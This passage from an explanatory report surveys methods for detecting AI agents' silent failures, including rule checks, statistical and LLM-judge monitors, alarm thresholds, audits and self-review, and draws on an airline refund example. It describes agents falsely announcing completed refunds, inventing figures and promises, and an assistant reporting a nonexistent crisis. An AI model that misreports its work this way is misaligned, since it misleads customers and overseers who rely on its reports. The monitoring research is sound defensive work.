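Naagarajan and Streif found an even larger distortion in methods for identifying the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while their activation-based method was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. The simple rule did well because of how the researchers labelled the steps. They replayed each failed run to find the first action that made the goal unreachable, but only 66 of 596 failures had one. For the others, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.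 When they scored only the failures where replay had confirmed such an action, the rule was barely better than chance.

### Rules based on the task

Rules are more useful when they reflect what the task requires. Dubey tested several on agents that gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One rule recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received. Another checks that the agent made every tool call the task needs. A third checks that each tool result is in a form the tool can produce.

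On the same runs, Dubey compared the rules with a statistical monitor that had learned what normal runs look like. Recalculating totals caught 60% of failures, or 96% when combined with the check for missing calls, and raised no false alarms on 63 successful runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in those runs, so the comparison favoured the rules. On 120 new runs, the unchanged rules caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 successes. On runs from a different model, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 successes.

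An even simpler rule checks whether the last step is empty or is just a tool call with no answer. In 30 runs without planted faults, it flagged all seven in which the agent had silently stopped early and no others.

These results depend on tasks having a known list of calls and a total that a program can recalculate. An airline could write a similar rule that a message announcing a refund must follow a successful refund call for the same amount. Listing the calls that a trip-planning request needs would be much harder. None of these rules catch a plausible but wrong value from a tool, because the agent's answer agrees with it.

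### Raising an alarm before the run ends

A detector has to raise an alarm before the run ends to prevent a mistaken booking, but it then has less evidence to go on. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much less. They used failed conversations and agent runs from five datasets: customer support, appointment booking, appeals for charity donations, AppWorld and ALFWorld. Three language models read each complete run and rated each turn's relevance to the failure.

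Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns received a high rating, depending on the dataset, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. People who rated 50 of the runs found a similar pattern. The raters knew how each run had ended, so a detector running live may recognise these turns even later, or may find useful hints in turns that looked unimportant in hindsight.

Their monitor learns only from whether past runs succeeded or failed. One part estimates the chance of failure from everything so far. It reacts early but is often wrong. A second part looks for the few turns that best explain past failures, which makes it slower and more accurate. The monitor combines the two and then decides at each turn whether to raise an alarm or wait. It tries to maximise

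α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay

where the operator chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that an alarm 20% of the way through would be right 70% of the time, and one at 60% would be right 80% of the time. If delay is simply the share of the run that has passed, then with α = 0.9 the early alarm scores 0.61 and the later one 0.66, so it pays to wait. With α = 0.5 they score 0.25 and 0.10, so the monitor should act early. A company might choose a low α for payments that are hard to reverse and a high one for routine questions.

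The monitor's highest accuracy, regardless of delay, ranged from 77.5% on the charity appeals to 94.3% on ALFWorld. The researchers compared it with asking a leading language model at every turn how likely the run was to fail. The language model was almost as accurate on customer support (87.2% against 87.4%) and AppWorld (78.5% against 78.8%), and more accurate on ALFWorld (96.6%). The small monitor did better on all five datasets when the researchers scored accuracy and earliness together. Each of its decisions cost less than $0.00003 and took about 0.03 to 0.11 seconds, while a call to GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents and took three to four seconds. Someone without past runs to train on could start with the language model and switch to the small monitor later.

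Dubey's statistical monitor needs no failed runs at all. It learns from normal runs to predict the next step's text, actions and timing, and measures how surprising each real step is. One strange step may mean nothing, so the monitor adds up the surprise with a standard method from quality control:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ)

Here *z*ₜ is the surprise at step *t*, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With κ = 0.5 and surprises of 0.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the sum is 0, 1, 2 and then 3. An alarm set at 2.5 sounds at the fourth step, although no single step was surprising enough to trigger it alone.

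This monitor adds up surprise across steps, so it is less useful when a run ends soon after a mistake. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the mistake, the monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than one that scored each step separately. When three steps or fewer remained, the advantage was 9 points. In a public collection of 1,882 runs by other agents, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the mistake. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of the failures at a setting meant to flag 5% of normal runs, so a respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch many failures in time.

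The monitor's success also depends on the kind of failure. Dubey planted faults in agents' runs and tested the monitor on nine sets of them. It caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the set, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent had received the wrong document. An agent that summarises the wrong document behaves much like one that summarises the right one. Checking the content of tool results helped detect garbled data, and the rule about the form of results usually triggered within a step of the fault.

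The agent's own mistakes were harder to detect than planted ones. Dubey found 11 failures in the 30 runs without planted faults. The monitor's ranking of these runs separated failures from successes no better than chance, and it caught only one of the three runs in which the agent had invented a figure. These are too few failures for a firm estimate, but they suggest that the monitor may perform worse in real use than it did on planted faults.

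Like the word-counting classifier, the monitor has to be calibrated for the setting where it is used. A monitor that Dubey calibrated on a Qwen model did barely better than chance on a Llama model doing the same tasks, with an AUROC of 0.527 and false alarms on 75% of normal runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

### Monitors for robots

A robot may break a cup only a moment after the first sign of trouble. In *Physical AI*, a survey of research on robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe monitors that look for four kinds of evidence. The table applies them to a robot that has to wash a particular cup.

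| Monitor | What it checks | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Whether readings are recent and the hardware works normally | A camera image that has frozen | The robot picking up the wrong cup |
| Action consistency | Whether successive planned movements agree | An arm that wavers between two ways of gripping | A steady reach for the wrong cup |
| Task progress | Whether the scene is getting closer to the goal | A gripper that keeps closing on nothing | Too much force on the cup, which a camera can't see |
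| Predicted outcome | What a learned model expects to happen next | A cup that is about to slip | A kind of accident that the model has never learned to predict |

Sensor checks take little computation and can run constantly, since many only compare timestamps or wait for a regular signal from each component. Judging progress is slower because it requires some understanding of the task. Prediction can give the earliest warning, but it will misjudge the danger if its model of how objects move is wrong.

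Gao and colleagues describe Sentinel, a system that combines two of these monitors to watch robots whose control program generates movements in short sequences. A fast statistical check compares each new sequence with the previous one and raises an alarm if they conflict. A slower model that interprets images is used only for problems that can wait, in which the robot moves consistently but gets no closer to its goal. In tests on simulated and real robots, the two together identified 18% more failures than either did alone.

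Models that judge success from video can be much less reliable in unfamiliar settings. The survey cites SuccessVQA, a system that uses a recording to judge whether a task succeeded. Its balanced accuracy on first-person videos was 99% for the training data but 62% for new data.

An accurate alarm can still come too late. The time between the alarm and the failure must be long enough for the monitor's calculation, the switch to another controller and the corrective movement. Tests that replay recorded failures can measure this interval. Measuring it in service is harder, because if a robot stops at an alarm and no accident follows, nobody can tell from that alone whether the alarm prevented an accident or was false.

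## Combining signals, setting the alarm and measuring what is missed

A service with a working detector still has to decide how many runs to flag. Advani reports results for three settings of the word-counting classifier. The table scales these results to 1,000 runs in which an agent claims to have finished. About 70 of those claims are false.

| Runs flagged | False successes caught | Precision | Extra reviews per extra failure caught |
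|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 62 | 31% | 8.3 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a setting. Going from 50 flags to 100 finds 14 more failures for 50 more reviews, but going from 100 to 200 finds only 12 more for 100 more reviews. The remaining 800 runs contain about 8 failures, so a reviewer would have to read about 100 of them to find one. These figures have wide margins of error. At the middle setting, the 95% confidence interval is 63% to 80% for recall and 40% to 60% for precision.

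The table also assumes that 7% of the claims are false. If the agent improves until only 1% are false, precision at the middle setting falls from 50% to about 12%, as in the earlier example. It falls to about 26% at the strictest setting and about 6% at the loosest. Reviewers will find fewer failures per hour and may wrongly conclude that the detector has broken.

### Adding a second piece of evidence

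A flag that is right half the time is a good reason to look further, for instance by reading the booking back from the database. Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure once the new result is in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a run failed divided by the probability that it succeeded:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears in failed runs, divided by how often it appears in successful ones. For the classifier's flag, that is 71.4% / 5.4%, or about 13.

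| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70/930 ≈ 0.075 | 7% |
| The classifier flags the run | 13.3 | 1 | 50% |
| The read-back also fails | 20 (assumed) | 20 | 95% |

A read-back that fails for 80% of false successes and 4% of true ones would give a ratio of 20. True successes might fail because a new refund takes a minute to appear in the database. An airline would have to measure its own ratio. With a base rate of 1%, the same two pieces of evidence give a probability of only 73%.

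The lack of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio of about 0.3 lowers the probability of failure from 7% to 2%.

Treating every flag alike wastes information, because the 50% failure rate among flagged runs is an average. Among the 50 highest-scoring runs, 72% are failures, compared with 28% of the next 50. A service with enough labelled runs can convert each score into a probability of failure.

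### Signals that repeat each other

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that a flag from the classifier doesn't change the probability of a failed read-back, either among failed runs or among successful runs. If it does, the second ratio must be calculated using only runs that the classifier has flagged.

The error can be large. Suppose the airline adds a second classifier, also with a ratio of 13, and both flag a run. Multiplying the two ratios gives a 93% probability of failure. But if the second classifier is in effect a copy of the first, its flag adds no information and the probability is still 50%. Using the same model to judge a run twice has much the same problem, because it will probably repeat any mistake caused by a misunderstanding.

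Different models also repeat each other's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation:

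effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges could provide more than the equivalent of 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

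Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel also had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found about the same number for 32 models, 1.97 to 2.23 votes depending on the task. They also found that replacing one or two members of a small panel with weaker models could make it more varied and slightly more accurate. The replaced models were among the strongest but made much the same mistakes as each other.

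Different kinds of detector are more likely to complement each other than similar ones. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient, in correct runs by agents that work with patients' records. A rule-based checker caught 71%, a majority of six LLM judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%. If their misses were independent, both methods would miss about 4% of errors (29% × 13%), close to the 3% they actually missed. The test can't show how many false alarms the combination would raise, because Ghafouri had used the checker to choose the correct runs.

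Combining Advani's classifier with the best judge helps less. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41, and a weighted average of the two raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. Both use the same transcript, whereas a database query adds new information.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Once a service has a probability of failure, the decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the run failed, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because it is a mistake only if the run succeeded. Staying silent costs *pL* on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

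*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose an unnecessary review of a refund takes $5 of an employee's time, while a missing refund that nobody catches costs $200 in phone calls, a card dispute and the customer's trouble. The threshold for review is a 5/205, or 2.4%, chance that the refund is missing, so the airline should review a refund even when it has very probably gone through. Now suppose someone asks a chat assistant which of two films is longer, to settle a friendly argument. A needless warning might annoy them twice as much as a wrong answer would. The threshold for a warning is then a 2/3, or 67%, chance that the answer is wrong, so the assistant should usually just answer.

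Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and only then applying the costs. The airline can then change its threshold when its costs change, without retraining. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same threshold for computer-security alerts, but also sends analysts very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below it.

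The rule changes if a check costs the same whether or not it finds a failure, as a human review usually does. The service then pays *C* for every alarm, and the threshold becomes *C*/*L*. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this version for agents that can hand a decision to a person. For the refund, the threshold moves only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so it hardly matters which version the airline uses. For the question about films, *C*/*L* is 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so a check with that cost would never be worthwhile.

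If each review costs $5 and each missed failure costs $200, the total cost for 1,000 runs is as follows. This assumes that a review always finds the failure and prevents the whole loss.

| Setting | Cost if 7% of claims are false | Cost if 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| Strictest of Advani's settings | $7,050 | $1,070 |
| Middle setting | $4,500 | $870 |
| Loosest setting | $2,600 | $1,010 |
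| Review everything | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Of these settings, the loosest costs the least at a 7% base rate, and the middle one costs the least at 1%. A review can therefore be worth its cost even when its precision is only 12%.

If an automatic database query costs one cent, the threshold for running it is 0.005%. The airline should therefore run the query on every refund and have employees check only the cases that the query doesn't resolve.

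*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a more capable reviewer who takes over the task but still gets it wrong with some probability. That probability is added to the threshold for handing a task over. If employees mishandle 3% of the refunds they take over, the airline should hand over a refund only when the AI's probability of failure exceeds 2.5% + 3% = 5.5%.

The costs are estimates. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of human review from the reviewers' time and hourly rate. The cost of a missed failure is harder to estimate. A company that counts only its own losses will set the alarm threshold too high, because the customer bears part of the damage.

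Letting a model decide for itself when to ask for help is risky. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them either act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, when it was 91%. If the penalty for a wrong decision is four times the penalty for asking, a model should switch from asking to acting at 75%. Telling GPT-5-mini the penalties and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. But once a service has a probability and the two penalties, a line of ordinary code can apply the threshold exactly.

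None of this works if the probabilities are wrong. If a system reports a 1% chance of failure for refunds that fail 4% of the time, the airline will leave them all unchecked.

### Counting the failures that nobody caught

An airline that reviews only flagged runs might find 50 failures without knowing whether it missed 20 or 200 more. Three methods can estimate the number missed.

The most direct way to measure missed failures is a random audit, in which someone fully checks a random sample of the runs that the detector did not flag. At the middle setting, 900 runs are unflagged and about 20 of them are failures. An audit of 100 unflagged runs should find about two failures, but it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding none. If it finds none, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends up to 3.6%, or about 32 missed failures, so the detector's recall could be between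 61% and 100%.

Small samples can also make false-alarm rates look better than they are. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. If 5% of runs contained faults, its precision would be 100% at the observed false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% at the top of that rate's confidence interval.

An audit also counts only the failures that the auditor can detect. An employee who reads a transcript will probably miss the lost refund, just as an LLM judge would, so the auditor has to check the database too. If auditors find 80% of failures, the airline should divide their count by 0.8. To estimate that 80%, two auditors can check some of the same runs independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes such a method for factory-style inspection, based on how many defects each inspector found alone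 and how many both found.

The second method is to plant faults deliberately and count how many the detector flags. The airline can copy a correct run, delete the refund call but keep the closing message, and feed the copy to the detector without affecting a customer. Mohammadi shows why the detector should also see the original. In a simulated support desk, a judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four types of fault. None of these faults changed the reply, so the judge couldn't have detected them. It flagged the correct originals exactly as often. A better measure is therefore

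discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

which was zero for this judge. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole run and told it to check every step, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of the 100 correct runs. But it flagged only 18% of runs in which the one fault was an invented promise to the customer.

Planting faults deliberately is a good way to find the kinds of failure a detector misses. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs from which a required laboratory check had been deleted. Giving the judges the agent's reasoning as well as the medical data also made them worse at detecting misreported values.

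Overall recall on planted faults is less useful because nobody knows how closely those faults resemble the agent's own mistakes. A detector that catches 90% of deleted refund calls may catch very few misread dates. Simulations can mislead in other ways. One of Dubey's results depended on an assumed accuracy for the judge, and it failed when Dubey measured a real judge.

The third method uses the overlap between two detectors. Biologists count animals this way, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains: they mark the animals they catch, return later and see how many of the second catch carry a mark. Suppose one detector finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first detector found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests that it finds two-thirds of all failures. Its 40 would then be two-thirds of the total:

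total ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different failures, so about 10 are missing from both. A version of the formula corrected for small counts gives nearly the same answer, (41 × 31 / 21) − 1 ≈ 59.5.

Someone has to confirm the failures first, because false alarms inflate the estimate. If 10 of the 40 cases the first detector flagged were false alarms that the second did not flag, the estimate should be 30 × 30 / 20 = 45. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

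The more serious bias comes from failures that both detectors tend to miss. Suppose there are 100 failures, and 40 are bookings on the wrong date that neither detector flags. The two lists can still contain 40 and 30 failures, with 20 on both, so the formula will still give 60. Detectors with a common origin are especially likely to miss the same failures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared programs that detect AI-written text, and found a correlation of 0.43 between the misses of two programs from the same developer. But two programs of different designs raised false alarms on human writing almost independently. Of 1.77 million pages, 5,278 were flagged by both programs, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent.

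Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much the choice of sources matters. The study counted agents' actions instead of their failures, but the statistical problem is the same. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the programs that forward log records, so that about 7% of actions appeared in no log. An estimate from two similar logs, which lost records in the same outages, was 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro also used a record of the final state of the environment, the interval contained the true number in 269 of them. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems.)

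The estimate can be wrong without any visible sign. In a simulation where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. An airline would therefore do better to compare a text classifier with a database check than with a second text classifier. It also needs random audits, because a failure that neither detector can detect won't appear in their overlap.

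### Eight weeks in one production system

Most of these measurements come from benchmarks. Records from working systems are scarcer, partly because, as *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out, failures that trigger no alarm seldom get into bug reports or incident reviews. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a rare detailed account of a working system, a personal assistant that Wu runs. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and research papers, and sends the results by chat message. By June 2026 the assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

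Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a script saved the error messages where the next step expected research findings. The language model that read them wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. The remedies included a one-line change that stopped diagnostic messages from entering the data.

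A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, through complaints such as "this digest looks shallow". Wu then set aside half an hour a week for reading the output, with no programming allowed, and this kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. An LLM that reviewed each day's output also found real problems, including two bugs in itself.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the existing checks could have prevented them. None could have, although two incidents had given partial warning. In 12 cases, the checks didn't cover that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

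The zero doesn't measure how many failures the tests prevented, because a prevented failure would never have entered the collection. The same selection explains why the tests discovered almost none of these failures. The reasons for the misses are more informative, because they show that the checks mostly guarded against problems somebody had already thought of. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate while the number of checks grew.

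The 70% may not apply elsewhere either, because it comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, who was also its user and knew what the output should look like. The people who ran the system also classified the incidents, and failures that nobody had noticed by June are not included. An airline can't have an employee read every conversation, but it can have one read a random sample each week without knowing which conversations the detector flagged.

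Two of Wu's discoveries concern detectors that had stopped working without anyone noticing. In one, 67 checks had been running empty instructions for months and reporting success each time. Wu found them by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught. In the other, backups had been failing for 60 days, and the tools that Wu used to investigate returned nothing because the operating system had denied them access. The investigation recorded the empty results as normal. A read-back of a refund can go wrong in the same way, so it should distinguish "no refund exists" from "the query was not allowed".

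### When models, users and tasks change

A threshold that suits the service now may not suit it months later. The agent's model may fail less often, or in ways that look different. New customers may write differently, which affects a detector that uses their messages. The airline may start selling hotel rooms, which the classifier wasn't trained on. Advani's classifier, for example, did noticeably worse on newer models and on a different business than on the runs it was trained on.

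Changing the detector can also change its flag rate. Mohammadi ran the same judge with the same instructions on a newer version of the software that runs the model. On faults the judge couldn't detect, its flag rates fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. It was no better at detecting these faults, but a service that counted its flags would have appeared to improve.

Suppose that after a model upgrade, the airline's detector flags 60 runs in 1,000, down from 100. Two very different situations would produce this drop.

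| | The agent has improved | The detector has stopped recognising most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 70 |
| Failures caught | 7 | 10 |
| False alarms | 53 | 50 |
| Failures among the 940 unflagged runs | 3 | 60 |

Reviewing the flagged runs hardly helps distinguish these situations, since precision is 12% in one and 17% in the other. A random audit of 100 unflagged runs does help, because it would probably find no failures in the first situation and about six in the second. Even an audit this small is therefore worth repeating after every upgrade.

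The airline can also rerun a fixed set of planted faults whenever it changes the agent's model, the instructions, the judge or the underlying software, to check whether the detector still flags the kinds of fault it used to catch. It should add new faults as the agent takes on new tasks, and keep the old ones so that the results remain comparable.

If the airline retrains the detector using labels only from the runs that the old version flagged, the new version learns nothing about the failures that the old one missed, and it may miss the same kinds of failure. The random audits supply labels from unflagged runs, but few of those runs are failures. At a failure rate of 2% among unflagged runs, finding 50 failures would take about 2,500 checks, which is practical only if a program can do most of the checking.

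## Responding to a suspected failure

Once a detector has flagged the conversation about the $686 refund, the airline's agent can check again, ask the customer a question, say what may be wrong, repair the booking, undo a change or hand the case to an employee. A bad choice can cause a failure where there was none. For example, if the agent resends every refund that has a 10% chance of being missing, it will pay about nine in ten of those customers twice.

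The table applies the earlier alarm rule to three probabilities of failure. The entries are judgements, not measured results.

| Action | 10% | 50% | 95% | Customer's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check again | Read the booking and refund records before confirming anything | Also check a second source, such as the payment system | Check once more just before a repair, in case the refund was only late | Not needed |
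| Ask a specific question | Not if the records can answer it | "Did you want the 14th or the 15th?", if the doubt concerns the request | "The 15th now costs $40 more. Shall I still book it?" | The answer can give it |
| Say what may be wrong | Only if waiting could hurt the customer | "I've requested your refund, but I can't see it yet" | "Your refund didn't go through, and you're still on your old flight" | Not needed |
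| Repair | No | Not until a check has settled the matter | Yes, then read the records back | Needed for anything beyond the flight and amount already agreed |
| Undo | No | No, but make no further changes | Reverse a change the customer didn't ask for | Needed if it could cost them money or a seat |
| Hand over | Have an employee check if no query can | The same, before the customer leaves if possible | Transfer the case if the agent can't repair it | Not needed within the airline, but the agent should say so |

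The database query uses few resources, so it comes first at every level. The other actions are mainly for doubts that remain afterwards. If an employee has to review the case, the customer needn't hear about it unless the review finds a problem.

An employee who takes over the conversation needs to know what the agent has already done. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, recommends passing on the original request, the conversation, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handover, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. The advice is sensible but has little evidence behind it. Xu's agent succeeded in 84% of runs with a monitor and 76% without one, but handovers can't explain the improvement, because the monitor handed over only three times and only one of those runs succeeded.

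### When a second look spoils a right answer

For work that leaves no record, such as advice or a calculation, checking again often means asking the model to review its own answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites early evidence against this from Huang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

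Later results are more favourable but uneven. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that newer models increasingly can, though longer chains of correction bring diminishing returns. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found gains on most tasks, especially logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Self-review turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases on those puzzles, but in up to 13.25% on harder reasoning and expert questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%, so the review lowered its accuracy slightly.

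Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for when a review pays. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer is wrong, *R* the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = *pR* − (1 − *p*)*H*

and a review helps if *p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*). Zhang measured these rates for 29 open models. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

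For more recent models, the rates can be calculated from *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which asked 13 models to choose among four designs for software that runs language models. Each model could consult a simulator that recommended a design, but the researchers had put a flaw in the simulator. The flaw made the recommendation wrong in half of the problems and left it right in the rest. After choosing, the model had to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered.

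The last three columns of this table apply the formula to the measured rates.

| Model and task | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Net gain per 100 answers at *p* = 10% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, software design | 0.7% | 67% | +6 | +33 | +63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, software design | 17% | 20% | −13 | +2 | +18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 4% | 48% | +1 | +22 | +46 |
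| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19% | 35% | −14 | +8 | +32 |

Astra should review almost every answer, whereas Terra should review an answer only if it is at least 46% likely to be wrong. These are rough guides because Astra's repair rate comes from only 21 wrong answers, and the formula assumes that review works equally well on all wrong answers, although the ones that look most doubtful may be the hardest to fix. During the review, the models in the design study could also open files they had skipped at first, so some of the repairs came from new information.

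Across all 13 models, the review corrected 179 choices and made 50 worse, including 46 in which the model abandoned a correct recommendation. Finding a real flaw sometimes contributed to the wrong choice. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design, in some cases because the flaw didn't affect which design was best.

Suspicion can itself make a model more likely to change its answer. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against its specification before choosing, it solved 59 of the 87 problems with a wrong recommendation, up from 34, but only 60 of the 87 with a right one, down from 76. They note that the instruction may have suggested that something was wrong. In a smaller test, they told models to consider whether a flaw changes which design is best before dropping a recommendation because of it. With that prompt,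 the review restored all nine correct recommendations that the models had abandoned, though the models abandoned one more. With the standard review, two of seven were restored and the models abandoned another two.

A fresh session may also help. *Cross-Context Review* cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same text appeared to come from someone else. The average rate of these failures was 64.5%. More rounds of self-correction are less promising, since *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy usually levels off after one or two, and that repeatedly revising open-ended answers makes more and more correct ones wrong.

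Repairing software can break features that already worked, even when the agent knows what failed. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), coding agents received feedback and tried again. Between the second and third rounds, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on tests of features that had already worked fell from 95% to 90%, though GPT-5.3-Codex's rose to 100%. After a repair, an agent should therefore repeat the whole outcome check, not just the part that failed.

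### What users think of a robot that admits its mistakes

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested how people react when a robot shows that it knows it has failed. Each of 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the puzzles the robot failed by design: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held the piece. Some participants saw one of these failures three times, and others saw each failure once.

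Every participant experienced three levels of robot awareness. With no awareness, the robot carried on in silence. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any fixes. With full awareness, it named the fault, apologised and, if the fault was a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, corrected it.

Participants trusted the robot more and thought it more intelligent when it showed partial or full awareness than when it stayed silent. The paper reports these effects as coefficients in a statistical model, without standardised effect sizes. For trust, the coefficients were 1.01 for partial awareness and 1.72 for full awareness. For perceived intelligence, they were 0.83 and 1.43. If the model used its software's default settings, partial and full awareness multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by about 2.7 and 5.6, and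 the odds of a higher intelligence rating by about 2.3 and 4.2.

The benefit depended on the failure. Adding up the coefficients of a second model gives these effects on trust:

| Failure | Partial awareness | Full awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | −0.97 (not significant) | −0.42 (not significant) |
| Misplaced piece | +1.88 | +2.49 |
| Failed grasp | +2.70 | +3.73 |

The robot's admission that it had frozen brought no significant benefit and may have done harm. Some participants had taken the pause for normal processing, and Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that calling it a failure may have undermined their trust. For the other two failures, partial and full awareness didn't differ significantly, so a robot that suspects a mistake but can't identify it may still benefit from saying so. One participant was happy to help, but another complained that the robot asked for help "rather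 than noticing and trying to fix it itself".

The researchers scripted both the failures and the robot's responses, so the experiment measures how much users value detection if it works, but not whether a robot could detect these failures. The robot was also never wrong about having failed. Participants could usually see the mistake for themselves, whereas the airline customer hasn't noticed anything, so admitting the failure would give them bad news as well as show competence.

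Admitting a failure may not be enough on its own. Thierauf and colleagues showed 20 people online videos of a robot with a jammed gripper and asked how far they would rely on it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot scored 2.3 when it failed silently and 2.7 when it said only that it couldn't pick up the object, not a significant difference. It scored 3.8 when it explained that its gripper was jammed, 4.0 when it declined in advance and waited for another instruction, and 4.5 when it proposed and carried out another method. The last three scored significantly higher than the first two. The vague admission in the tangram study may have worked better than the bare one here because it told people what they could do next.

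People may also prefer a robot that fixes its mistakes without asking. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that did so restored trust better than robots that waited for approval. This only weakly supports letting an airline agent do the same, because a robot can usually move an object back, but a seat the agent gives up may go to someone else.

### Asking before apologising

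The tangram robot apologised only for real failures. A real detector also raises false alarms, and a system that apologises after one tells the user it failed when it had succeeded. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), a program that monitored people's faces raised about one false alarm in every two trials. All of these came from people's reactions to other things the robot did, including relief that it was working properly again.

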